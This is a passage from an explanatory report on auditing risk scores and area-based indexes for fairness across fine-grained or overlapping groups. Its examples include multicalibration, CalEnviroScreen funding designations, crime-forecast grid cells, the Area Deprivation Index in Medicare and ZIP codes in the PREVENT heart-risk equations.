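| Yan and colleagues, calibration slope | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Yan and colleagues, C statistic | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| Au and colleagues, predicted ÷ observed risk | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Au and colleagues, C statistic | 0.008 | 0.022 |

Differences between fine groups appear in both audits, but in three of the four comparisons the differences between coarse groups are larger. The Boston result is therefore not a general rule, although these audits divided only Asian patients, or Asian and Hispanic patients in Yan and colleagues' case, into finer groups. Detailed data were again incomplete, as 24.3% of the Asian adults in Au and colleagues' study had not given a specific ethnicity.

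### Fairness gerrymandering

Social groups can also overlap. A Black woman belongs to one group by race and another by sex, and a score can treat both groups fairly on average while failing people who belong to both. In 2018, the computer scientists Michael Kearns, Seth Neel, Aaron Roth and Zhiwei Steven Wu called this "fairness gerrymandering". Suppose a score is meant to find 400 people who need care, and misses the following numbers:

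| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 40 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| White | 0 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Total | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |

Separate audits by race and by sex each find equal false negative rates, but the score's false negative rate is 40% for Black women and White men and zero for everyone else. This can happen without anyone intending it, and training a model to have equal error rates by race and by sex does nothing to prevent it.

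Checking every combination of characteristics soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 combinations, or 59,049 groups if the auditor may leave some characteristics unspecified. Kearns and colleagues therefore used a program to search for the worst-treated group among all those a simple rule could define. They measured unfairness as the gap between a group's error rate and the overall rate, multiplied by the share of the population that belongs to the group and could suffer the error.

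If the 400 people in the table come from a population of 800, Black women who need care make up 12.5% of it. Their gap is 20 percentage points, so the measure is 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.025. A group with only eight people in need and the same gap would score 0.002. This weighting keeps a program from reacting to random errors in tiny groups, but it also lets a model pass with a very large gap for a tiny group. Kearns and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, finding the most unfairly treated group is as hard as a learning problem with no known efficient method. Their program used faster methods that could miss that group.

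### Multicalibration

Another response is to correct the score itself. Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum proposed in 2018, requires the score to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, even if the groups overlap. In simplified form, for every group G and every score v,

|average of (y − v) among members of G with score v| ≤ α

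Here y is 1 for people with the outcome and 0 for everyone else, and α is the largest error the designer will accept.

A program can meet this condition through repeated corrections. It finds a group and a score where the condition fails, changes those people's score to their true rate, and searches again. Suppose 1% of the population belongs to one group and has a score of 0.3, and 40% of these people have the outcome. Raising their score to 0.4 lowers the average squared error for the whole population by 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001. This average starts no higher than one and cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must end. If each correction affects at least a share q of the population and closes a gap larger than α, the program needs at most 1 / (q·α²) corrections. For q = 1% and α = 0.05, the limit is 40,000.

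The program needs a lot of data to estimate the true rates. An auditor needs about 250 people to measure a rate of 20% to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. With ten possible scores, the auditor needs about 2,500 people in every group, and more for all the estimates to be right at once. When there are too many groups to list, finding one that fails can be as hard as finding the worst-treated group with Kearns and colleagues' method. The program also needs data that identify the groups, so a hospital that records only "Asian" cannot directly calibrate its scores for Korean patients.

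Multicalibration doesn't make error rates equal either. In the example where patients had a 70% or 20% chance of admission, the score was perfectly calibrated in both groups, but the false negative rates were 22% and 53%.

### Groups found by search

A model may fail for patients who share something that nobody recorded. Subgroup discovery looks for such patients by clustering cases without predefined categories. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise an enlarged heart and tried this method on a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. A program sorted one part of the collection into 15 groups by the images' appearance and the model's predictions. The researchers then assigned 22,281 separate test images to the same groups.

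The model's accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the discovered groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups based on recorded features such as age, race and the angle of the X-ray. Many of the discovered groups reflected how the image was taken or whether it showed medical devices, and few had a clear link to demographic traits. One consisted mostly of men with a high body mass index, and the model detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts in that group.

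The comparison exaggerates what the search added, because the program used the model's predictions to form the groups. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the model had labelled almost all the images as showing an enlarged heart, and it was right about 61% of the time. Anyone could produce such a group by collecting a model's positive predictions, and it doesn't identify a kind of patient for whom the model works badly. The researchers could not find what the images in some other groups had in common.

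A group found by searching for high error rates needs to be tested again on new data, because its high rate may be partly due to chance. Suppose a score has a true error rate of 20% in every group, and an auditor examines 100 separate groups of 30 people. By chance alone, the worst group will have an observed error rate of about 40% on average. If the auditor then tests 30 new people from that group, the expected error rate is 20%.

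Bissoto and colleagues guarded against this by forming the groups on one set of images and measuring accuracy on another, though both sets came from the same collection. Ren, Győrffy-Kerekes and colleagues (2026), in *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional*, also tested their findings on a separate health study, the UK Biobank. They first used a US health survey to find the kinds of people for whom PREVENT was worst at ranking the risk of death from cardiovascular disease. In survey participants held back for testing, AUROC was 0.88 for the better half and either 0.78 or 0.73 for the worse half. The paper gives both numbers, but only 0.73 lies inside its stated margin of error. Among 355,122 people in the UK Biobank, the figures were 0.76 and 0.71. This gap was in the same direction but only a third to a half as large. Differences between the two populations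 may explain part of the drop.

Even a gap that persists in new data may not mean the model is faulty. In one of Ren and colleagues' simulations, the score used the same rule that generated the data, yet the search found one half with an AUROC of 0.88 and another with 0.69. The worse half contained people with middling risks, whose outcomes are hard to predict with any model.

### The case against ever finer groups

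The most basic objection to small groups is statistical. If a score's true error rate in a group is p and the auditor observes n people, the 95% interval around the measured rate is approximately

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With an error rate of 20%, the margin of error is ±1.4 percentage points for 3,000 people and ±14 points for 30. For a false negative rate, n counts only people who have the outcome. About 3% of the emergency visits in Boston led to a return within three days. At that rate, the 774 visits by Korean patients would include about 23 returns, with around 16 in each test set, and the margin of error would be about ±20 points.

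Other audits also lacked the data to assess some groups precisely. Yan and colleagues estimated a calibration slope between 0.92 and 1.10 for 19,528 Mexican patients, but between 0.54 and 1.36 for 861 Puerto Rican patients, of whom 44 developed cardiovascular disease. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) audited an osteoporosis score but left out two of its six racial groups because the researchers could not accurately estimate how common the disease was in them. In *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity*, an audit of a model that detects lung disease, every comparison between White and Black patients was inconclusive because the Black group had only 107 examinations. Its 616 examinations of Asian patients were enough to show that the model found 43% of their cases, compared with 75% for White patients.

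A finding of no significant disparity is hard to interpret. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) note in *KAISEN* that it can mean that no disparity exists, that the auditor examined the wrong features, or that the group was too small.

Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If an auditor runs 100 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences exist, an average of five will be significant by chance. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Movva and colleagues made 312 comparisons, so each had to be significant at the 0.016% level. The correction prevents false alarms but makes real disparities harder to detect. For the group of 30 people, it would widen the interval from ±14 to about ±28 points.

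Privacy also limits what an audit can report about small groups. If a hospital has only three patients from one group and publishes that all three had a certain diagnosis, anyone who knows one of them learns that person's diagnosis. For this reason, Movva and colleagues left out diagnoses that appeared fewer than ten times in a granular group. Merging small groups protects people better, but it hides each group's results in the combined figure.

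People also disagree about category boundaries. The Boston study followed Census guidelines in counting Brazilian and Portuguese patients as White, a choice some scholars dispute. People may describe themselves differently in different places or at different times. Some auditors have no record of race and infer it from surnames, as in the lung study, or from addresses. A more detailed list of ethnicities may still miss errors that depend on language, income or the type of X-ray machine.

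### Estimates for small groups

Auditors don't have to choose between a noisy estimate for a small group and a single figure for everyone. Partial pooling combines the two:

estimate = w × (group's rate) + (1 − w) × (overall rate)

For a group of n people, the weight w is n / (n + k), where k is the variance of a single person's result divided by the variance of the true rates across groups. If the overall error rate is 20% and the groups' true rates have a standard deviation of five percentage points, k is 0.16 / 0.0025 = 64. If the auditor then observes a 40% error rate in a group of 30 people, w is 0.32 and the estimate is 26%. With 3,000 people, w is 0.98 and the estimate stays close to 40%.

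This protects an auditor who has picked the worst of 100 small groups, since most of that group's apparent disadvantage may be due to chance. But if the true rate in a group of 30 is 40%, the estimate will also be about 26% on average, which hides much of the harm. An auditor can reduce this error by pooling a group with similar ones, such as Korean patients with other Asian patients, but then has to decide which groups are alike. Publishing the unpooled rate and its interval beside the pooled estimate would show readers how much pooling changed the result.

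Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, take a different approach. In an earlier audit of a COVID-19 risk model, they had combined Asian, American Indian and other patients into a single group because each had too few people. Their new method starts from an identity:

group's false negative rate = overall false negative rate × (group's share of missed patients ÷ group's share of all patients with the outcome)

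If a score misses 20% of all patients with the outcome, and a group makes up 2% of those patients but 3% of the missed ones, the group's miss rate is 20% × 3/2 = 30%. Calculating the rate this way adds no information, but it lets the researchers estimate each share with models that learn from patients in every group. One model estimates how likely a person with certain features is to belong to the group. This model can also learn from outside records without risk scores or outcomes, such as those of other patients in the same health system. The method gives these records less weight when they fit the audited patients poorly. Because treatment can prevent a predicted outcome, the researchers define errors by what would have happened without treatment.

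In simulations with 100 to 2,000 patients, the new method always produced an estimate for every group, and its estimates varied less than those of the older method. With 200 patients, the older method sometimes had too little data to produce an estimate for a given group. But the new method assumes that, among patients with the same recorded features, group membership is unrelated to the outcome they would have without treatment. The Boston study gives reason to doubt this, because the same features predicted different risks in different granular groups. Wastvedt and colleagues report simulations in which the method was robust to violations of the assumption, but simulations cannot show how large the violations are in a real hospital.

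### The US federal categories

Estimates for granular groups are possible only if someone collects data on those groups. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the racial and ethnic categories for federal agencies in Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. Hospitals and researchers often use the same categories, but laws that require audits may prescribe their own.

In March 2024, OMB replaced separate questions about race and Hispanic origin with a single question. It also added a "Middle Eastern or North African" category for people whom the previous standard had counted as White, bringing the minimum number of categories to seven. Agencies must normally also collect more detailed categories, such as Chinese, Filipino and Korean, but OMB can exempt an agency if the benefit of the extra detail would not justify the burden or the risk to privacy.

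Agencies originally had until March 2029 to comply with the revised standard, and in September 2025 OMB gave them six more months. In December 2025, the US chief statistician, Mark Calabria, said that OMB was reviewing the 2024 changes, which were still in force at that time.

The new Middle Eastern category can change an audit even if no score changes. Suppose a score misses 30% of Middle Eastern patients who need care and 20% of the other patients in the old White category who need it, and Middle Eastern patients make up 5% of those in need in that category. Under the old standard, the false negative rate for White patients is 20.5%. Under the new standard, it is 20% for White patients and 30% for Middle Eastern patients, so the audit shows a gap of ten percentage points.

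People can also choose several categories, so the groups may overlap. The standard lets agencies count them in every group they chose, report common combinations separately, or put everyone who chose more than one category into a single multiracial group. A patient who ticks both "Asian" and "White" could affect the error rates of both groups in one audit and of neither in another.

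## Deployed systems that score places

California publishes the data, formula and results of CalEnviroScreen, its system for scoring neighbourhoods, so outside researchers could rebuild it and count how many places would gain or lose help if its designers had chosen differently. The system ranks the state's census tracts by how polluted they are and how vulnerable their residents are to pollution. The Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) builds it. OEHHA's parent, the California Environmental Protection Agency (CalEPA), uses the ranking to designate "disadvantaged communities", which by law must receive at least 25% of the money the state raises by auctioning greenhouse gas permits. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, puts their share since 2015 at no less than $5.8 billion.

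### From tract data to a designation

The current version dates from July 2026 and uses 23 indicators. August, Bangia and colleagues (2026), in *CalEnviroScreen 5.0*, work through the calculation for a tract in Parlier, a town near Fresno:

1. Give the tract a percentile for each indicator. Parlier's is at the 95th percentile for pesticide use and the 15th for traffic.
2. Average the percentiles within four components. Parlier gets 64.57 for exposure to pollution, 40.96 for environmental effects such as nearby waste sites, 88.54 for residents' health and 81.27 for socioeconomic factors.
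3. Combine the two pollution components, giving environmental effects half weight: (64.57 + 0.5 × 40.96) / 1.5 = 56.70. Average the two population components: 84.91.
4. Divide each result by the highest in the state and multiply by 10, which gives 6.88 and 8.78.
5. Multiply the two. Parlier's score is 60.4, in the top 5% of tracts.

CalEPA designates the tracts in the top 25%. Because the whole calculation uses ranks, a tract's status depends on how the Census Bureau draws the others. Suppose a state has 100 tracts and designates the top 25. If the highest-ranked tract is split into two identical halves, there are 101 tracts, and the one that was 25th becomes 26th. A quarter of 101, rounded down, is still 25, so that tract loses its designation even though its boundaries and residents have not changed.

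August and colleagues chose tracts because data exist at that level and tracts have roughly similar populations, typically 2,500 to 8,000. Data for the much smaller census blocks have wider margins of error. The researchers accept that the tool cannot detect differences within a tract.

The National Academies' *Constructing Valid Geospatial Tools for Environmental Justice* (2024) describes tools that use different spatial units, including block groups, tracts, ZIP codes, counties and tribal lands. One federal tool, EJScreen, displayed designations based on 2010 census data over its own 2020 data. The National Academies advise designers to consider scale when choosing indicators, alongside criteria such as validity and robustness, and to check each step of a tool's construction statistically and with the communities it describes. Under this advice, designers still choose the unit but must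 give a reason for it.

### Rebuilding the model with different choices

Huynh, Chin and colleagues (2023), in *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool*, rebuilt the previous version, 4.0, and matched all its designations. They then varied three choices by replacing percentiles with standard deviations from the mean, averaging the pollution and population scores instead of multiplying them, and adding health measures such as cancer and kidney disease. The two options for each choice give eight possible models, including the official one.

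| Change to the official model | Tracts that change designation |
|---|---|
| Average instead of multiplying | 1.4% |
| Add health measures | 4.3% |
| Replace percentiles | 5.4% |
| All three | 9.8% |
| Any combination (tracts that change at least once) | 16.1% |

Multiplying the pollution and population scores favours tracts that are moderately high on both. A tract with 6.5 for pollution and 6.1 for population qualified with a product of 39.7. One with 9.2 and 4.3 narrowly missed qualifying with a product of 39.6, though its average score was higher.

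Percentiles have a similar effect on extreme values. For a typical indicator, the 80th and 99th percentiles were 2.6 standard deviations apart and the 60th and 80th only 0.6, but the formula treats the two gaps as nearly equal. OEHHA uses percentiles because it wants to find places with many high indicators rather than one extreme reading, and because it trusts the order of the data more than the distances between values.

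The 16.1% is large when only a quarter of tracts qualify. But it counts every tract that changes under any of seven alternatives, so adding more models could raise it but not lower it. Huynh and colleagues also estimated that a tract's 95% prediction interval spans 44 percentile ranks at the threshold and 18 at the 95th percentile. A typical tract would move less than that. Neither result is an error rate, since nobody has a list of the truly disadvantaged tracts to compare the models with.

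Each choice also favours different people. Low birth weight is especially common among Black infants, so adding other health measures reduces its influence and takes designations away from tracts with large Black populations. The official model measures asthma by emergency visits, which can miss immigrants who rarely use emergency departments. When the researchers instead used survey data on chronic lung disease, the model designated more tracts where at least 30% of residents were born abroad.

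To estimate how much funding a designation brings, they compared tracts just above and just below the threshold, which should otherwise be similar. Using version 3.0 and funding from 2017 to 2021, they found that designation raised a tract's funding by 104% (95% confidence interval 62% to 145%). That amounts to $2.08 billion over four years for 2,007 tracts, if the effect at the threshold also holds for tracts far above it. The state had recorded some projects only by State Assembly district, so the estimate depends partly on the rule the researchers devised to divide that money among tracts.

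*Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool* (Huynh, Chin and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the study, gives the same funding estimates. Its abstract describes the model as highly sensitive but gives no figure. The 16.1% and the 44 ranks come from the 2023 preprint.

The preprint also tests how much someone could manipulate the model for political gain. The researchers assigned each tract to the party of its Assembly member, then used a computer to search for the indicator weights and methods that most helped or hurt one party. For the party with fewer designated tracts, the search could raise that number by 39% or cut it by 34%. This result shows that manipulation is possible, but it isn't evidence that any official has done it. August and colleagues acknowledge the concern and reply that public input and reproducible methods help prevent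 misuse. Another safeguard is that OEHHA doesn't draw the tracts, since control over their boundaries would add more ways to manipulate the results.

Huynh and colleagues suggest designating any tract that qualifies under at least one of several models. CalEPA did this in 2022, when it let tracts that had qualified under the previous version keep their status. The researchers estimate that this reduced the model's sensitivity by 40.7%, and that accepting their alternative model as well would reduce it by 71.0%. Some of that reduction is automatic, because a tract that qualifies under one accepted model no longer depends on the others. The method protects tracts from losing help arbitrarily, but it can't remove a mistaken designation.

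### The block-group test

All these alternatives still scored tracts. Huynh and colleagues also tested replacing the tract data for the five socioeconomic indicators with block-group data. They found no matching block-group figures for housing costs, so they built an approximation. They averaged the block-group values in each tract, weighted by population, and recalculated the tract's score. Only 1.9% of tracts changed designation in this test. Adding it to the main analysis raised the share of tracts that changed designation from 16.1% to 16.5%.

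The averaging removed the differences that smaller units could have revealed, so the result does not show that the unit hardly matters. If a tract contains two block groups of 1,000 people each, with poverty rates of 60% and 10%, the average is 35%, the same as the tract's rate. Residents of the poorer block group still share a score with their neighbours and cannot qualify separately.

The 1.9% probably comes from side effects of the method. One is the housing approximation, which had a correlation of 0.95 with the official indicator. Another is that unemployment rates were weighted by population, although they are shares of the labour force. Suppose a tract has two block groups, each with 1,000 residents and 40 unemployed people, but one has a labour force of 800 and the other of 200. Their unemployment rates are 5% and 20%, so the average weighted by population is 12.5%. The tract's true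 rate is 8%, because 80 people are unemployed in a combined labour force of 1,000.

To test designation by block group, researchers could rank the block groups themselves, designate the top quarter, and count the residents whose status differed from their tract's. Some differences would be noise from the smaller samples. The test would miss other differences wherever health or pollution data exist only for whole tracts, because every block group in a tract would get the same value.

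Community groups in the San Francisco Bay Area have asked for data at this level. Brightline (2026), an advocacy group there, argues that overcrowded single-room-occupancy buildings often get "deceptively moderate poverty scores". OEHHA concedes in its *Responses to Major Comments on the CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft* (2026) that a statewide tool may miss very local conditions, and it recommends using local data as well. Local data may help a city plan its own spending, but using it doesn't change a tract's rank.

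### New boundaries in 2026

Version 5.0 kept the formula but replaced the 2010 tracts with the 2020 ones, which increased the number of tracts from 8,035 to 9,106. It also used newer data and added two indicators, diabetes and small sources of toxic air pollution such as petrol stations. OEHHA stopped excluding estimates with high margins of error, saying that the exclusions had little effect on scores.

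About 80% of the tracts in the top quarter stayed there. But 183 tracts, about 2% of the state's tracts, moved by more than 30 percentile points. Of these, 38 had been above the 75th percentile, and OEHHA attributes most of their falls to redrawn boundaries, often where one large tract had been split into several. These falls are direct evidence that new units changed scores in a system used to allocate money. The size of the boundaries' effect is uncertain because the data changed at the same time. OEHHA could measure it by running the new data and formula on the old tracts.

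A tract's score can also fall when its boundaries haven't changed and its long-term residents are no better off. One tract in Hunters Point, a historically polluted part of San Francisco, doubled in population between versions. OEHHA thinks its score fell partly because wealthier people had moved into new homes. If a tract has 1,000 residents, 60% of them poor, and another 1,000 people move in, 10% of them poor, the poverty rate falls to 35% even though the original 600 poor residents are still there.

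Corrections to the data can also change a tract's rank. Reyes-Velarde (2026) reports in *Why S.F. neighborhoods are up in arms over new environmental rankings* that six tracts in San Francisco's Chinatown and Tenderloin were in the top quarter in the January draft but not in the final version. Both versions used the 2020 tracts, so new boundaries cannot explain the change. Between the two versions, OEHHA corrected four pollution indicators across the state. Because tracts are ranked against each other, a correction in one city can push a tract in another below the threshold.

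CalEPA softened the effect of the new ranking. Its final designation in September 2026, set out on OEHHA's *SB 535 Disadvantaged Communities* page, covers tribal lands and three sets of tracts:

- 2,259 tracts with overall scores in the top 25%
- 9 tracts with no overall score but pollution scores in the top 5%
- 436 tracts that overlap by at least 25% with a tract that qualified under version 4.0

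That makes 2,704 tracts, or 30% of the total. The overlap rule also needed a threshold, and CalEPA's *Preliminary 2026 Designation of Disadvantaged Communities Pursuant to Senate Bill 535* (2026) reports that the count differed by only two tracts for any threshold between 15% and 50%. The rule measures overlap by area, which may not match where people live. It also doesn't extend the designation of tracts that kept it in 2022 only because they were designated in 2017.

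Including the 436 tracts would reduce each designated tract's share by 16% if the same sum were spread evenly. But a tract that loses its designation can still receive some of the money, because the law reserves at least another 5% for low-income communities and households anywhere in the state.

### Crime forecasts for map cells

Some police forces use software to help decide where to patrol. It divides a city into cells, scores each one from past crimes, and flags the highest-scoring cells for officers to visit. Its hit rate is the share of flagged cells where a crime occurs during the forecast period. Making the cells larger raises the hit rate even if the forecast is worthless, because a larger cell is more likely to contain a crime.

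The table shows the hit rate for randomly chosen cells in a hypothetical city where crime is random and equally likely everywhere, with an average of 0.05 crimes a day in each 500-by-500-foot square. If a cell averages m crimes over a given period, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−m).

| Cell width | Hit rate, one day | Hit rate, one week | Area of 20 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 feet | 5% | 30% | 0.18 square miles |
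| 1,000 feet | 18% | 75% | 0.72 square miles |

Doubling the width of the cells and forecasting for a week instead of a day raises the hit rate from 5% to 75%, even when the forecasts have no predictive skill. The wider cells also quadruple the flagged area. With 20,000 residents per square mile, the 20 flagged cells would contain about 14,300 people instead of 3,600.

PredPol, one of the best-known US systems, used 500-foot cells. In a trial in Los Angeles and Kent, England, published in 2015, George Mohler and colleagues found that its algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts did. Several of the researchers had ties to the company, but the design was sound because it compared both methods on the same kind of cell. A 2023 investigation by The Markup, a news organisation, examined 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 0.5% matched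 a reported crime. Small cells and short shifts make a low hit rate likely even for a useful forecast, so interpreting that figure requires comparing it with the hit rate for randomly chosen cells.

Victor Rotaru, Ishanu Chattopadhyay and colleagues used tiles about 1,000 feet across, each four times the area of a PredPol cell, to forecast crime in Chicago a week ahead. Their 2022 study reported an AUROC of about 0.9, which many news reports described as 90% accuracy. But AUROC measures ranking, not the share of flagged tiles where a crime occurred, so it can't be compared directly with PredPol's hit rate.

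Researchers often use the prediction accuracy index to account for area:

index = share of crimes in the flagged area ÷ share of the city flagged

In the random city, the index averages 1 for cells of any size, but in a real city it depends on how much land the police flag. If the flagged land is 0.5% of the city and contains 5% of its crime, the index is 10. If it is 2% of the city and contains 12% of the crime, the index is 6.

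The index also depends on where the grid falls, because a cell that fits closely around a cluster of crimes includes less empty land. In a US government forecasting contest in 2017, Mohler and Michael Porter chose the size and rotation of their grid to maximise the index, and won 9 of the 20 categories that used it. The contest judged forecasts against crimes that happened after they were submitted, so the pair couldn't fit the grid to the answers. Their success shows that drawing better cells can be part of forecasting, but it also makes models tested on different grids hard to compare.

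Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which hired Geolitica's engineers, sells ResourceRouter, a system that directs patrols. In Britain, Amnesty International reported in 2025 that 32 police forces had used systems that forecast where crime will happen. That August, the British government announced £4 million for the first phase of an interactive crime map of England and Wales, which it wants in operation by 2030.

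The planned map would combine the locations of past incidents with data about people, including the behaviour of known offenders. One person's record could raise a cell's score and bring extra attention to everyone else who lives or walks there. Smaller cells would expose fewer bystanders but would come closer to identifying that person's home. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned predictions that an individual will commit a crime when they are based solely on profiling or personality traits, but the ban doesn't generally cover forecasts about places.

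## Deployed systems that score people by where they live

CalEnviroScreen scores a census tract, and funding goes to projects there. Other systems assign an area's value to everyone who lives there and use it to make decisions about each person. Medicare may pay more for a patient's care because of the patient's block group, and an insurer may charge a driver more because of the driver's ZIP code. These systems commit the ecological fallacy, because a value that is accurate for an area can be wrong for someone who lives in it.

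### Medicare and the weight of home values

The Area Deprivation Index (ADI) ranks US neighbourhoods from 1, the least deprived, to 100. Gopal Singh, a health researcher, created it in 2003 from 17 census measures, including poverty, education and home values. The University of Wisconsin publishes a version for census block groups. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has used it to adjust payments to accountable care organisations, which are groups of doctors and hospitals that share responsibility for the cost of their patients' care. Under rules for 2023, an organisation could get larger advance payments if more of its patients received certain low-income benefits or lived in a block group at or above the 85th percentile. The rules therefore counted rich patients in those block groups but missed poor patients elsewhere who did not receive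 the benefits.

The Area Deprivation Index multiplies each measure by a weight and adds up the results. Singh's weights apply to standardised measures, which have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The Wisconsin researchers applied them to the raw values, so measures in dollars counted far more than measures in percentages. In an example from *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index* (Petterson, 2023), a median home value of $96,800 contributes −6,660 to the score and a poverty rate of 21% contributes 0.02. Home values and income together make up 98.8% of that score. An index built from those two measures alone matched the published percentile for about 93% of block groups and was off by one point for nearly all the others.

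Petterson then standardised the measures and counted the block groups that would reach the 85th percentile.

| Place | Published index | Standardised index |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, D.C. | 0% | 16% |
| California | 1.5% | 16.0% |
| Ohio | 28.7% | 18.3% |
| Kansas | 30% | 13.2% |

Nationally, only 54% of the block groups that qualify on the standardised index also qualify on the published one.

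Deprivation scores understate deprivation in expensive cities partly because the Census Bureau records home values only for owner-occupied homes. In *The development of the community deprivation index*, Robst, Cogburn and colleagues (2024) found 43 block groups whose rank rose by more than 90 points under a revised index. Median home values there were over $1 million, but owners occupied only 1.5% of the homes, so the prices of a few flats had made whole neighbourhoods of tenants look rich.

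In *The Area Deprivation Index Is The Most Scientifically Validated Social Exposome Tool*, Powell, Sheehy and Kind (2023) defended the Wisconsin index by pointing to nearly 1,000 peer-reviewed articles. Petterson replied that almost any decent measure of deprivation correlates with health. In *Validating 8 Area-Based Measures of Social Risk for Predicting Health and Mortality*, Limburg, Rehkopf and colleagues (2025) compared area-based measures by linking the records of 2.8 million primary care patients to census data. The Wisconsin index and a standardised version of it were both among the strongest predictors of high blood pressure, diabetes and chronic kidney disease. In small towns and rural areas, though, the Wisconsin index did not predict high blood pressure, while the standardised version remained a good predictor.

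Medicare has since adopted the revised index, called the Community Deprivation Index. AJMC (2024) reported that a new area measure would replace the ADI in one payment model, ACO REACH, for 2025. That model ends on December 31, 2026, according to Jones Day's *Take the LEAD*. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, also chose the revised index for a payment model covering surgery. In that model, a patient counts as an economic risk if their block group is above the 80th percentile, regardless of their own income, according to CMS's *Transforming Episode Accountability Model (TEAM) Community Deprivation Index (CDI) Calculation Specifications* (2025).

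Surveys reach few people in each block group, so CMS uses partial pooling to blend each figure with the one for the surrounding tract. The tract's figure gets more weight when the block group's figure has a large margin of error, or when block groups in the same tract differ little. Where a figure is missing, CMS substitutes the one for the tract, county or state. A block group's score may therefore partly describe a much larger area. In Robst and colleagues' analysis, blending alone moved 23.5% of block groups into a different tenth of the ranking.

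Standardising the measures and updating both them and their weights moved 70.4%. With all the changes, the Bronx's average rank went from 27 to 77 and Brooklyn's from 9 to 50. The block groups stayed the same, so these shifts came from the formula and the data. An agency that tested only different boundaries would have missed them.

### Patients who differ from their neighbours

Even a better formula can still describe only the area. In *Comparisons of individual- and area-level socioeconomic status as proxies for individual-level measures*, Moss, Johnson and colleagues (2021) used survey records for about 2.8 million US adults to test how often an area's income matches a household's. They classified households, tracts and counties as either above the relevant US median income or at or below it. Tract income misclassified 38% of people: 21% had low household incomes but lived in richer tracts,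 and 17% had high household incomes but lived in poorer ones. County income misclassified 42%, and a coin toss would misclassify about 50%. The data and the rule were nearly the same in both tests, so the difference of four percentage points between tracts and counties is almost entirely a scale effect.

The choice of unit also changed how strongly income appeared to affect survival. People with above-median household incomes had 68% lower odds of dying within about seven years. The odds were 22% lower in richer tracts than in poorer ones, and 20% lower in richer counties than in poorer ones. Some of the gap between households probably reflects age, since retired people tend to have lower incomes and the models did not adjust for age.

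An area value can also reflect things that household income does not, such as the quality of local housing. Limburg and colleagues found correlations of only 0.11 to 0.33 between area measures and patients' own education, occupation and household poverty. Area measures were generally better at predicting the three diseases, while education and household poverty were better at predicting death. But the personal data came from surveys between 2005 and 2022, and the diagnoses from 2019 to 2021. An old survey answer may no longer match a patient's income, which would make the area measures look better by comparison.

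For an agency that wants to offer help, a more direct test is to ask people what they need. Highmark Health, an insurer and health system based in Pennsylvania, screened patients for problems such as hunger, unstable housing and lack of transport. Brignone, LeJeune and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Reported Social Determinants of Health and Area-Level Social Vulnerability*, compared the answers of 401,697 people with a federal index that ranks tracts by social vulnerability. Their counts show what would happen if Highmark offered help to everyone in the most vulnerable fifth of US tracts:

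- Of the 21,859 respondents living there, 5,301 reported a need, so 76% of the offers would go to people who had reported none.
- Those 5,301 were 9% of all respondents with a need, so the exclusion error would be 91%.

The second figure looks worse than it is, because only 5.4% of respondents lived in those tracts, and offering help to the same number of people at random would miss about 95% of those in need. The screening also counted anyone who declined to answer as having no need. Another large study, *Area-level social determinants of health and individual-level social risks*, found that three area indexes also differed little between patients with and without reported social risks.

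Using smaller areas does not reliably solve this. The standardised ADI performed equally well for tracts and block groups in Limburg and colleagues' data, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Linking Health Records to Census Bureau Data* (2026). Two units can predict disease equally well on average and still put different patients above a threshold, so this result does not show how often changing the unit would move a patient across the threshold. *Integrating Social Determinants of Health With Treatment and Prevention* (Maroko, Doan and colleagues, 2016) found that in eight New York State counties, deprivation measured at a 10-kilometre scale was more strongly associated with hospital admissions than deprivation measured at 20 or 30 kilometres or across the region.

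The size of the area can also affect racial groups differently. *Validity of geographic-level social determinant of health metrics in pancreatic neuroendocrine tumors* studied 179 patients and found that the median poverty rate for Black patients was 21.4% in their immediate neighbourhoods, 25.2% in their ZIP codes and 18.8% in their counties. Compared with the neighbourhood figure, these patients' surroundings looked poorer by ZIP code and less poor by county, but only the ZIP code difference was statistically significant.

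### The ZIP code in heart-risk equations

PREVENT, a set of heart-risk equations that omits race, lets a doctor enter the patient's ZIP code. The equations then use the Social Deprivation Index for that area, which combines seven measures, including poverty, education and car ownership. Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* describes US heart guidelines' adoption of PREVENT in 2026.

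Some cardiovascular risk scores include deprivation because poorer people have more heart disease. *Use of social deprivation status in primary prevention cardiovascular risk scores* argues that leaving it out may widen the gap between rich and poor, and Scotland's risk score already includes it. PREVENT measures deprivation by ZIP code, but ZIP codes are large and were designed for delivering mail. *Predicting Hospice Use Among American Indian/Alaska Native Persons with End-Stage Kidney Disease* notes that a single ZIP code can contain neighbourhoods ranked anywhere from 1 to 100 on the Area Deprivation Index (ADI). PREVENT also sorts its deprivation index into three bands, so two neighbours on opposite sides of a ZIP boundary can get different risk estimates even if their blood pressure, cholesterol and other results are identical.

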